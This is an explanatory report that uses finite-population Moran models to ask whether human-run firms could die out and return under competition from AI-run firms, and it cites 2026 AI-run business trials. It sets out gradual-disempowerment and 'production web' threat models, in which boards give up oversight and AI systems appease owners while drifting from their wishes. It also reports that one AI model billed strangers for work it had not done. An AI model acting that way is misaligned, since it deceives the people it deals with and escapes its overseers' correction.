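# Can human-run firms come back? Extinction, re-entry and irreversibility in finite-population models of competition with AI-run firms

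## The claim that human-run firms could disappear for good, and the terms needed to model it

Finite-population models are probability models from evolutionary biology. Each follows a fixed number of individuals of two types that copy and replace one another, partly by chance and partly according to how well each type does. Game theorists use the same models for competing strategies. In this report, the individuals are firms, and the two competing types are firms run by people and firms run by artificial intelligence (AI).

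In a human-run firm, people make the main business decisions, whatever software they use. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make those decisions, even if people own the firm or do physical work in it. If AI-run firms do better, human-run firms may dwindle and disappear. Some researchers think this loss would be permanent.

### The displacement argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a danger they call gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human labor and thinking bit by bit and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. They contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. In the preprint of the same paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that companies which keep strict human oversight become uncompetitive, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". People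 who expect this also have less reason to invest in human skills, so the skills may decline before AI has overtaken them. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers-advice organization, adds that this could happen even if developers keep AI systems from seeking power, and reports disagreement over how serious the problem is.

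*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) gives a more concrete version of much the same story. In its "production web", tech companies develop software that reads a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

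Critch tells four versions of this story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and in the fastest, software organizations trading in a digital currency take over within a couple of years. He argues that the ending stays the same because competitive pressure acts as a control loop that favors faster production, whoever carries out each step. If he is right, a model can leave out who automates what and keep only the rate at which each type of firm spreads.

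In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI-run firms would spread faster mainly because they can be copied. An AI-run firm can duplicate its best manager, or a whole team that works well together, for the price of the computing, while a human-run firm cannot because it consists of people. Patel takes the point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. The argument is a conjecture, and Patel was only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

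There is also a case against a general AI advantage. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that are held back by their weakest skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 (the harmonic mean of the two scores), and so does a writer with the scores reversed. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. Teams of people can therefore beat AI systems that are more capable than the average person. But once AI systems coordinate so well that output per worker keeps rising with firm size, large AI-heavy firms can take over the market, and where they outcompete human firms, human employment falls suddenly. How much better AI-run firms do is therefore unknown, and a model of displacement has to let it vary.

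There seems to be no published model in which human-run and AI-run firms replace one another until one type is gone, though several come close. Imas and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no further entry would be profitable. In such an economy, a type of firm that has vanished returns as soon as it would be profitable, because entrants don't need an existing firm to copy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formalizes the competitive pressure ("No firm can afford to be the one that holds back"), but it has a single period and identical firms, so no type can die out. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses evolutionary selection, but the units that replicate are AI agents inside economic hierarchies.

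### Is "human-run" the property that matters?

Several people who replied to Critch's post thought he had blamed automation for a different failure. They argued that a company whose AI systems faithfully serve its shareholders will also automate fully, join the same web of trades, produce as efficiently as its rivals, and then use the proceeds as its owners wish. On this view, the disappearance of human-run firms need not hurt anybody. Critch's stories end badly because the owners at some point stop getting what they want, and the critics found no explanation of why that happens.

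One reply added that looking after human interests only slightly weakens a participant's position in competition. If the average participant in an economy reinvests 99% of income and another reinvests 95% because it spends more on human ends, the reply estimated that the bigger spender's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss of just under a third, since 10,000 raised to the power (0.95/0.99 − 1) is about 0.69. Another reply pointed out that a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown, and would have capable AI advisers to warn them in time.

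Critch answered that alignment, meaning how well a system's conduct fits what people want from it, comes in degrees, and that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In his account, a board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that its decisions still suit the owners. Because these meetings slow the company down, the board tells the system to carry on without them, although the system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. The critics replied that a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment, and the two sides did not resolve the disagreement.

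They disagreed much less about displacement itself, since both expected competitive firms to automate their decisions. They disputed whether people would suffer for it and what research would help. A model that counts human-run firms therefore tracks something both sides recognize, but a count of zero does not measure harm. The count does have some bearing on harm if Critch is right about the meetings. A board that still checks and corrects the main decisions is close to what makes a firm human-run, and the board gives up that check when its firm changes type.

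Critch later wrote of "extinction by industrial dehumanization", but a reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* doubted that people would die this way. The reader expected a deliberate or accidental use of very advanced technology to kill everyone quickly instead, even if people had nominally solved the problem of controlling AI. A model of competing firms assumes that no such disaster interrupts the competition.

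### What "irreversible" can mean

The phrase "effectively irreversible" could describe three situations. A return may be impossible, because once there are no human-run firms, no sequence of events leads back to one. It may be possible but slow, with an expected wait so long that nobody alive at the start could plan for the return. Or it may be possible, and even quick, but cost more than anyone will pay.

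Human-run firms might be unable to return, might take a long time to return, or might cost too much to bring back, and each claim needs its own evidence. The first is about the rules of the process, and a single workable route back refutes it. The second is about a length of time, which someone can estimate and perhaps shorten. The third depends on who is paying, because a sum that no investor would put up might be small for a government that wanted human-run firms for reasons other than profit.

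Observation alone would not tell the three apart, because fifty years without a human-run firm would fit any of them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that a failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible needs to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

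### Three firms, state by state

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In an industry of three firms, for example, the state could be the number of human-run firms, which is 3, 2, 1 or 0.

The statistician Patrick Moran published the rule of movement in 1958 as a model of genes in a population. Each step of a Moran process has two random draws. One picks a firm to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness. The other picks a firm to remove, with all three equally likely. The copy replaces the removed firm, so the number of firms stays constant. If both draws pick the same firm, nothing changes.

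Fitness here means only how readily others copy a firm. A human-run firm has fitness 1, and an AI-run firm has relative fitness r. When r = 1, neither type has an advantage. Suppose r = 2, which is an illustrative value, not an estimate.

Start with two human-run firms and one AI-run firm. Their fitnesses are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4, so the AI-run firm has a 2/4 chance of being the one to copy. For the human-run count to fall, the other draw must remove one of the two human-run firms, which has probability 2/3. The chance of a fall is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. For the count to rise, a human-run firm must supply the copy (1/2) and the AI-run firm must go (1/3), which gives 1/6. In the remaining half of cases the count stays at two. The same arithmetic for the other states gives the whole chain:

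| Human-run firms now | Chance of one fewer | Chance of no change | Chance of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 4/15 | 3/5 | 2/15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, all three firms are AI-run. Whichever firm the draw picks, the copy is AI-run, so the number of human-run firms stays at zero forever. A state that a process cannot leave is called an absorbing state. When one type takes over the whole population, this is called fixation, and the other type is extinct.

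The states with one or two human-run firms are transient, meaning the process eventually leaves them for good. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) gives the same result for a Moran process of any size, where only the two uniform populations last. This happens fast in the three-firm industry. Starting from two human-run firms, after ten steps there is a 51% chance that no human-run firm is left, a 41% chance that no AI-run firm is left, and an 8% chance that the industry is still mixed. So the AI-run firm dies out about four times in ten despite having twice the fitness of its rivals, because luck can outweigh a large advantage in a small population.

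The top row of the table is absorbing too, so under the copying rule an industry with only human-run firms could never have acquired an AI-run one. Yet somebody must have founded the first AI-run firm without an example to copy. The rule leaves out this kind of entry, which corresponds to mutation in biology. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) says that the end states are absorbing "due to the absence of mutations", and the exact solution in Moran's own paper was for a population with mutation in both directions. The model makes extinction permanent by assuming that newcomers only copy, so using it as evidence that human-run firms could never return would be circular. It does specify what would make return impossible, which is that no newcomer is ever human-run without a human-run firm to copy. Even a small chance of such a newcomer would mean that extinction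 is not permanent.

### Why the number of firms has to be finite

Much of evolutionary game theory works with infinite populations. Its standard tool, the replicator equation, follows the share of each type and leaves out chance. If x is the share of human-run firms, the simplest version is

dx/dt = −(r − 1) · x · (1 − x).

When r is above 1, the human-run share shrinks, and it shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. The ratio of human-run to AI-run firms at time t is its starting value multiplied by e^(−(r − 1)t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the two shares start equal and r = 2, human-run firms make up about two billionths of the total at t = 20, which is two millionths of a firm in an industry of 1,000.

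This error is harmless for many purposes, but it gives the wrong answer about whether human-run firms can return. If conditions change at t = 20 so that r drops below 1, the equation predicts that the human-run share will grow back from two billionths, without anyone founding or paying for a new firm. With 1,000 firms, the number of human-run firms would almost certainly have reached zero long before then, and the change in r would not bring them back because there would be none left to copy.

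*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* derives the replicator equation from the Moran process by letting the number of individuals N go to infinity, which removes the random term and leaves the deterministic equation. (For fixed fitness, the Moran process leads to a version divided by the average fitness. This changes how fast the share declines, but the share still never reaches zero.) Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert show in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that different copying rules lead to different replicator equations, and that behavior derived for infinite populations can change qualitatively in finite ones. Extinction is the clearest example, because it can happen in a finite population but not under the replicator equation.

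Finite models are harder to solve, as the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes, but they give the rates at which a population moves between states, where the deterministic equation may show only that the outcome depends on the starting point. The difficulty is manageable as long as the count changes by at most one per step. In that case, according to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, simple recursions give both the probability of fixation and the expected time to reach it, whatever the details of the copying rule.

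## Setting up the model: which firms, which types, which rule of replacement

The recursions for the chance and speed of fixation work with many copying rules, so the modeller has to choose one. The modeller also has to decide which firms belong to the population, what separates human-run from AI-run firms, how large the AI advantage is, and how many years a step represents. The choice of rule can determine, before any calculation, whether extinction is permanent.

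### Which firms belong to the population

In a Moran process, any firm can copy any other, and all of them compete with one another for survival. A market of ten firms, such as the cafés in a small town, fits this best, because the owners know each other's businesses and share the same customers. But if the town loses its last human-run café, somebody can copy one from the next town, so extinction in a market this small is not the loss predicted in the displacement argument.

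That argument concerns the whole economy, so the population could include every firm. But then a barber could copy a shipping company, and a single r would have to cover both, although it very probably differs between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, a company that gives AI systems real businesses to run, thought AI could already run a vending-machine business without people. He thought it would need about two years to do the same for a company like Walmart and five for health care. The dates are guesswork, but it is plausible that AI will be able to run simple businesses first.

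An industry of about a hundred firms is a compromise, because its firms are similar enough for a single value of r to make sense and few enough for chance to matter.

In a Moran process, the chance that the number of human-run firms falls by one is r times the chance that it rises by one, whatever the size and mix of the population. (In the three-firm example with r = 2, 1/3 is twice 1/6 and 4/15 is twice 2/15.) A larger population only increases the net loss needed for extinction. Starting from an even split, human-run firms die out after a net loss of five in a market of ten, and after a net loss of fifty in an industry of a hundred. If r is close to 1, each change is almost a coin toss, so chance alone soon produces a net loss of five, but a net loss of fifty requires either a real advantage for AI-run firms or a very long time.

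Whatever population the modeler picks, the model includes the number of firms but not their sizes. If a few large AI-run firms took most of an industry's sales, ninety small human-run firms could survive on the rest, and the count would suggest that human-run firms were doing well. The total number of firms is also constant, which may be wrong if AI makes it very cheap to start one.

### Two types or a scale of delegation

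Real firms can be hard to classify as human-run or AI-run. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys small online businesses and runs them with a network of AI agents called Steve. Some rules are set by the owner and others are learned by the system, and together they determine whether the software acts on its own, acts and notifies the owner, asks the owner first, or blocks the action. For example, an owner could let it issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

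If the owner raises the limit to $300, then lets the software set prices, then lets it hire, at some point the firm changes type, although nobody decided that it should. A two-type model can only show this gradual change as a sudden jump. It can also put a firm whose owner still challenges the software's decisions in the same type as one whose owner approves them all unread. That difference could matter a lot for whether human-run firms can come back, because the first firm still has somebody who knows how to run it.

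A scale of delegation would capture this but make the model harder to solve. With two types, an industry of 100 firms has 101 possible states. With four levels of delegation it has 176,851, and the simple recursions no longer apply because the population no longer moves back and forth along a single line. Letting firms differ individually adds even more states. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) give every member of a population its own payoffs and have to track who plays which strategy, so N members with two strategies have 2^N states, a 31-digit number for 100 firms. They calculated results for populations of two to eight and simulated larger ones.

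Two types of firm, human-run and AI-run, are enough to examine a claim that one type disappears, provided the modeler defines them before counting. One workable test is to classify a firm as human-run if a person can overturn decisions on prices, hiring and large purchases, and sometimes does. A firm where nobody has used that veto for years would count as AI-run.

### Replacement or conversion

Under the Moran rule, a firm disappears and a copy of another takes its place. This suits an industry that changes through closures and new entrants. The rule describes changes within existing firms poorly because, as Foster and colleagues point out, a player selected in the Moran process cannot decline the strategy on offer. If the model described existing firms, a thriving human-run firm would hand its decisions to AI because it had been drawn at random, whatever its managers wanted.

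For firms, then, the removal draw has to mean closure, and selection happens only when the founders of a new firm choose which existing firm to copy. Closures in this model are random, so an AI-run firm's only advantage is that newcomers copy it more often; it does not tend to last longer than a human-run firm.

Where existing firms convert, a pairwise comparison is more realistic. A firm looks at another firm, picked at random, and compares profits. It adopts the other's type with probability

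p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(π_own − π_other))),

where π is profit and β is how strongly a difference in profit sways the decision. This is the Fermi function, which comes from physics. If the two firms earn the same, the chance of copying is one half. If β is zero, profit makes no difference and every comparison is a coin toss. If β is very large, the firm always copies a more profitable rival and never a less profitable one.

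LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, used this rule for a population of 100 AI researchers who follow or ignore ethical guidelines. With their β of 5, a payoff gap of one hundredth of a researcher's starting endowment makes a switch to the strategy with the higher payoff about 1.05 times as likely as the reverse. They also note that a researcher can switch to a strategy with a lower payoff.

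The two rules are closely related. If every AI-run firm earns the same amount Δ more than every human-run firm, then under pairwise comparison the human-run count is e^(βΔ) times as likely to fall as to rise. Under the Moran rule the ratio is r. Choosing βΔ = 0.049 makes e^(βΔ) equal to 1.05, and the rules then favor AI-run firms equally. The table shows one step in an industry with 50 firms of each type:

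| Rule | One fewer human-run firm | No change | One more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, r = 1.05 | 25.6% | 50.0% | 24.4% |
| Pairwise comparison, βΔ = 0.049 | 12.9% | 74.7% | 12.3% |
| The same, but human managers refuse one in twenty conversions to AI | 12.3% | 75.4% | 12.3% |

Under conversion, each step is less likely to change the number of human-run firms, but a step can occur without waiting for a firm to close. The choice of rule therefore affects the speed of extinction but not its probability.

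Managers who convert their firms to AI management give up their own jobs, so they may refuse even when conversion would be more profitable. As the bottom row shows, if human managers refuse just 5% of the conversions that the formula would otherwise produce, the ratio drops from 1.05 to slightly below 1 and the AI advantage disappears. The Moran rule does not include such refusals. However, managers cannot stop founders from opening new AI-run firms, so their refusals protect human-run firms only to the extent that change comes through conversion.

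Both rules share a weakness: a firm, or the founder of a new one, considers what others earn but not what it would earn itself. Foster and colleagues call such rules extrinsic and show how far they can mislead. In the game they study, cooperators pay into a pot that everybody shares, and defectors share the pot without paying, so a defector always earns more than an otherwise identical cooperator. They prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator, and random switches are equally likely in both directions, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run. This holds even when the pot is so productive that each player would earn more by cooperating.

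Firms could make a similar mistake. Suppose the AI-run firms in an industry earn more because they have the best locations. A human-run firm on a side street would not get a better location by copying their management, and it may lose the customers who came for the owner. It would still be likely to convert if it judged by other firms' profits. This problem does not arise when all firms of a type are identical, but it is a reason to distrust the model when they differ.

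Foster and colleagues compare these rules with two that do not rely on imitation. Under introspection, a player compares its payoff with what it would earn from the other strategy. Under aspiration, it compares its payoff with a target. Neither rule has an absorbing state, because a player can adopt a strategy that no one else is using. An AI-run firm that missed its profit target could put people back in charge even if no human-run firms were left. Choosing either rule therefore assumes that human-run firms can return, just as choosing the plain Moran rule assumes that they cannot.

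Introspection also assumes that a firm can work out what it would earn under human managers and that it could find such managers. Both assumptions would be doubtful decades after the last human-run firm closed. Starting from the Moran rule and adding re-entry as a separate rate with its own cost is more transparent, because anyone who disagrees with the assumption about re-entry can see it and change it.

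### AI-run businesses in 2026 and the value of r

Nobody seems to have measured r, but during 2026 several companies let AI systems run real businesses.

In Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI system called Mona hires staff, orders stock and manages the place, while people make the coffee. It lost 93.8% of its 300,000 kronor stake (about $28,000) in under three months, leaving 18,486 kronor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays some elementary mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison objected that suppliers and the police had to spend time on the system's errors, and wanted a human to check any action that affects outsiders. If Andon Labs added this check, the café would be somewhat closer to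 a human-run firm.

The 93.8% overstates how badly the café trades because much of the money went on one-time setup costs, as Daily Sabah reported. A later update, Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

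Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An AI system called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions and has a board of advisers at Andon Labs. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

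In the newest results, from December 2026, three AI models thought up and ran five online businesses each for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business had $1,000 of capital, 77 hours of trading and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, before the cost of computing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had $300 and 72 hours each and earned nothing. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

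Skyfall's businesses have done better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. According to Skyfall AI, the second had been losing revenue for five years before it stabilized, so the 3% shortfall may be an improvement. But a human owner at Skyfall sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. On a strict reading, these are human-run firms that use a lot of software, so the best commercial result among these cases is evidence in favor of human-run firms.

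AI systems look stronger in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ends a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,514.70. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said at a business conference that AI performs better in simpler operations, and he doubted that people could do much better than AI at running a real vending machine. So r might be near 1 for vending machines and well below 1 for cafés.

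None of these figures estimates r, which measures how readily others copy AI-run firms. Profit affects r only through how founders and investors respond to it. Foster and colleagues write fitness in the Moran process as 1 − ε + επ, where π is the payoff and ε, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the payoff affects fitness. Suppose a human-run firm earns 1 and an AI-run firm earns 2. If ε is 1, r is 2, but if ε is 0.05, r is only 1.05. So if AI-run firms earn twice the profit, r could be anywhere from just above 1 to 2. Skyfall's 127.7% is also a revenue figure, which leaves out costs.

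Nobody opened a second café nearby with the same money and a human manager for comparison, either. New human-run cafés often lose money at first too. In the one comparison with human-run businesses, Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. But Claude's businesses traded for little more than three days, and the typical business has presumably been around for longer.

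A handful of firms also could not reveal a small advantage. If r is 1.05 and half the firms are AI-run, a newcomer copies an AI-run firm with probability 0.512 instead of 0.5. If r were 2, that probability would be far enough from 0.5 to reach two standard errors after about 36 newcomers, but with r at 1.05 it would take about 6,700. The AI systems would change during that time. Andon Labs switched the café from Google's Gemini to an OpenAI model within its first three months, so even that one café's results come from two different models.

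If copying follows profit at all, the businesses that AI ran without human approval suggest that r is below 1 for now, at least in shops, cafés and small online businesses. Setting r above 1 assumes better AI systems. Those may not be far off, since according to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own.

### From steps to years, and the standing example

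The Moran process measures time in replacements, so converting it to years requires a turnover rate. A generation is N replacements. In an industry of 100 firms, it lasts ten years if newcomers replace ten firms a year, and twenty years if they replace five. Because firms are removed at random, an average of 37 of the original 100 remain at the end of a generation, while some newcomers have already entered and been replaced.

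The US Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics and Eurostat's business demography data record how many firms open and close each year. Ten in a hundred is a round number roughly in line with their figures for whole economies, but a study of a real industry should use that industry's own rate. Even that rate would not fit the model exactly, because the model holds the number of firms constant and openings rarely equal closures. Closures alone would also miss firms that change type without closing, as could happen when a company like Skyfall buys one. AI may also make replacement faster, if founders can start and abandon AI-run firms within days.

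The running example is an industry of N = 100 firms with ten replacements a year and r = 1.05, under the Moran rule and, at first, without re-entry. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and the value of r is not based on any measurement. It represents a slight but lasting advantage, which is more interesting than a large one because it is much less obvious that it would be enough to wipe out the other type. The example also keeps r constant however many AI-run firms there are. If automated companies preferred to trade with each other, as in Critch's production web, r would rise as they spread.

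From an even split, the expected number of human-run firms falls by only 0.12 in the first year, while chance typically moves the count by about two in either direction. After ten years the expected number is 48.8, with a standard deviation of 7, and the probability of 55 or more human-run firms is about one in five. With r = 2, the expected loss in the first year would be 1.7 firms.

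## Calculating the chance that human-run firms die out

Under the Moran rule without re-entry, a mixed industry always ends up with a single type of firm. A type's fixation probability is the chance that it is the one that remains. In the running example of 100 firms with r = 1.05, the chance that human-run firms die out ranges from 4.8% to almost 100%, depending on how many firms AI runs at the start.

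### From one replacement to the final outcome

Let i be the number of AI-run firms in an industry of N firms, and φ(i) the probability that they eventually take over. The states i = 0 and i = N are absorbing, so φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1.

For any mixture in between, consider the next replacement. The number of AI-run firms rises by one with probability T⁺(i), falls by one with probability T⁻(i), and otherwise stays the same. The chance of takeover from i must equal the average of the chances after that step, weighted by how likely each result is:

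φ(i) = T⁻(i) · φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] · φ(i) + T⁺(i) · φ(i + 1).

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* solves this equation by working with the differences between neighboring values. Collecting terms gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) · [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = T⁻(i) / T⁺(i).

The ratio γ(i) is the chance that the number of AI-run firms falls divided by the chance that it rises. Replacements that leave this number unchanged don't affect the ratio, so two industries with the same ratios have the same chance of extinction, even if changes are rare in one and frequent in the other.

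The first difference, φ(1) − φ(0), is simply φ(1). Multiplying it by γ(1) gives the next difference, multiplying that by γ(2) gives the one after, and so on. All N differences together must add up to 1, which is the whole climb from φ(0) to φ(N). Therefore

φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)].

Starting from i AI-run firms instead of one, the chance is the sum of the first i differences:

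φ(i) = φ(1) · [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(i − 1)].

In the three-firm industry with r = 2, both ratios are 1/2, so a single AI-run firm takes over with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4/7, or 57%. This fits the earlier count, in which AI-run firms had won in 51% of cases after ten steps and 8% were still undecided.

The derivation does not require the ratios to be equal. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) uses the formula for games in which an individual's fitness depends on how many others play each strategy. A textbook chapter, *Moran Process*, works through a small case. In a reading group of four students, one cites a new preprint and three cite a standard textbook, and each habit becomes more attractive as more students share it. The ratios are 2, 3/4 and 0, so the probability that all four students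 end up citing the preprint is 1 / (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) = 2/9. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) applies the formula to groups of 100 people who imitate one another while playing alongside AI agents whose behavior never changes.

### A constant advantage

If AI-run firms have the same relative fitness r in every mixture, each γ(i) is 1/r. The sums are then geometric series, and the formula shrinks to

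φ(i) = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

With no advantage (r = 1), it becomes i/N, so each type's chance of taking over is its share of the firms. For N = 100 the formula gives:

| AI-run firms at the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.05 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 1% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10% | 38.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 92.0% | over 99.99% |
| 90 | 34.9% | 90% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

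The 5% advantage makes a lone AI-run firm almost five times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage, but it still fails 19 times in 20. Most new types disappear while they are rare, because a few unlucky closures are enough to remove them. If fourteen firms are AI-run at the start, the chance that AI-run firms take over is about even.

A single AI-run firm is no more likely to take over a larger industry. As N grows, r^−N approaches zero and the firm's chance approaches 1 − 1/r, which is 4.76% for r = 1.05. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, found it surprising that a type with an advantage in every mixture can fail so often even in a huge population. By the same formula, 62 AI-run firms have about a 95% chance of taking over an industry of ten thousand firms or of a million. In a large industry, the chance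 depends on the number of AI-run firms and hardly at all on their share.

The column for r = 0.9 is closer to what happened in 2026, when the shops and cafés that AI ran without human approval mostly lost money. If r stayed at 0.9, a single AI-run firm would take over the industry about three times in a million, and even an industry that AI already half ran would revert to human management in more than 99% of cases. A prediction of displacement therefore depends on r rising above 1 and staying there, because chance alone is unlikely to cause displacement in an industry of this size.

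The formula also covers firms that convert instead of closing. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) derives it for pairwise comparison, with e to the power of the weighted profit difference in place of r. When that number is 1.05, an even split again gives a 92% chance that human-run firms die out. If human managers refuse one in twenty of the conversions to AI, the chance falls to about 47%. Precise figures like these call for caution, because a change in how firms decide that is far too small to notice in data on individual firms can move extinction from likely to about even odds.

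### A lone human-run firm among AI-run firms

The same calculation works in reverse. Suppose 99 firms are AI-run and one is human-run. The probability that the human-run firm's type takes over is

(r − 1) / (r^N − 1),

which is 0.038% in the running example, or about one chance in 2,600. A lone AI-run firm among 99 human-run ones had a chance of 4.8%. The two differ by a factor of r^(N − 1), here 1.05^99, or 125.

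A pairing of paths that Antal and Scheuring use in a proof about waiting times explains this factor. If a sequence of replacements lets a single AI-run firm take over the industry, the same sequence run backward lets a single human-run firm take over. Reversing the sequence turns a net 99 gains for AI-run firms into a net 99 losses. In every mixture a gain is 1.05 times as likely as a loss, and the other factors in the two sequences' probabilities cancel, so the original sequence is 1.05^99 times as likely as its reverse.

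An advantage of 5% per replacement thus becomes 12,400% over the whole contest. In an industry of ten firms, the factor would be only 1.55. If someone founded a human-run firm after an extinction and conditions had not changed, human-run firms would almost certainly die out again, though founders could keep trying. If r had meanwhile dropped below 1, the factor would favor human-run firms instead. How hard it is to come back from a single firm therefore depends heavily on why human-run firms died out and whether that reason still holds.

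When fitness depends on the numbers of each type, r^(N − 1) no longer applies. The general rule is that the chance for a lone human-run firm, divided by the chance for a lone AI-run firm, equals the product of all N − 1 ratios γ(i).

### When AI-run firms gain from one another

So far we have assumed that an AI-run firm has the same advantage whether the other firms in its industry are run by people or by AI. Critch's production web, in which automated companies trade mostly with each other, suggests that the advantage grows as more firms become AI-run. An AI-run firm that can negotiate a contract in seconds gains little from that speed if its suppliers take a week to reply.

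Suppose, again for illustration, that AI-run firms have a relative fitness of 0.9 when there are at most thirty of them and 1.1 when there are more. The first thirty ratios are then 1/0.9 and the other sixty-nine are 1/1.1. The general formula gives a takeover probability of 0.2% starting from one AI-run firm, 3.6% from ten, 14% from twenty, 44% from thirty, 78% from forty and 92% from fifty.

In an industry with this threshold, a lone firm of either type is unlikely to take over the industry. A lone AI-run firm has a 0.2% chance, compared with 1% if it had no advantage or disadvantage, and a lone human-run firm among AI-run ones has a 0.007% chance. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, describe such cases as ones in which selection opposes change.

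Human-run firms would be secure in such an industry until something other than ordinary copying pushed the number of AI-run firms past the threshold. If one firm was already AI-run and a software supplier persuaded thirty client firms to switch in the same month, the chance of takeover would jump from 0.2% to 49%. Earlier failures of AI-run firms would not have given any warning of this, because they all happened below the threshold.

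Nowak and colleagues found that in a large population, where fitness changes linearly with the number of each type and fitness differences are small, a lone newcomer has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if the threshold is below one third of the population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives the intuition that the invading type, averaged over an invasion, has about a third of its interactions with its own kind.

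A takeover that selection favors under this "one-third law" can still be very unlikely. Suppose that, in a market of 100 firms, a lone AI-run firm is 1.2% less fit than its human-run rivals, the two types are equally fit when there are thirty AI-run firms, and 99 AI-run firms are 2.8% fitter than the last human-run one. A single AI-run firm then takes over with probability 1.04%, compared with 1% by luck alone. Selection favors the takeover in the technical sense, but human-run firms survive in almost 99% of cases. If all these differences are about ten times as large, the chance of a takeover falls to 0.46%, because the early disadvantage is then strong enough to stop most newcomers before there are thirty AI-run firms.

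The milder version also shows that a new type's performance in its first months can be misleading. The lone AI-run firm does worse than its rivals, yet its type is slightly more likely to take over than a type with no disadvantage. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that such cases exist for every finite population size. They cannot occur in an infinite population, where a type that loses ground while rare never becomes common.

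### When human-run firms gain from scarcity

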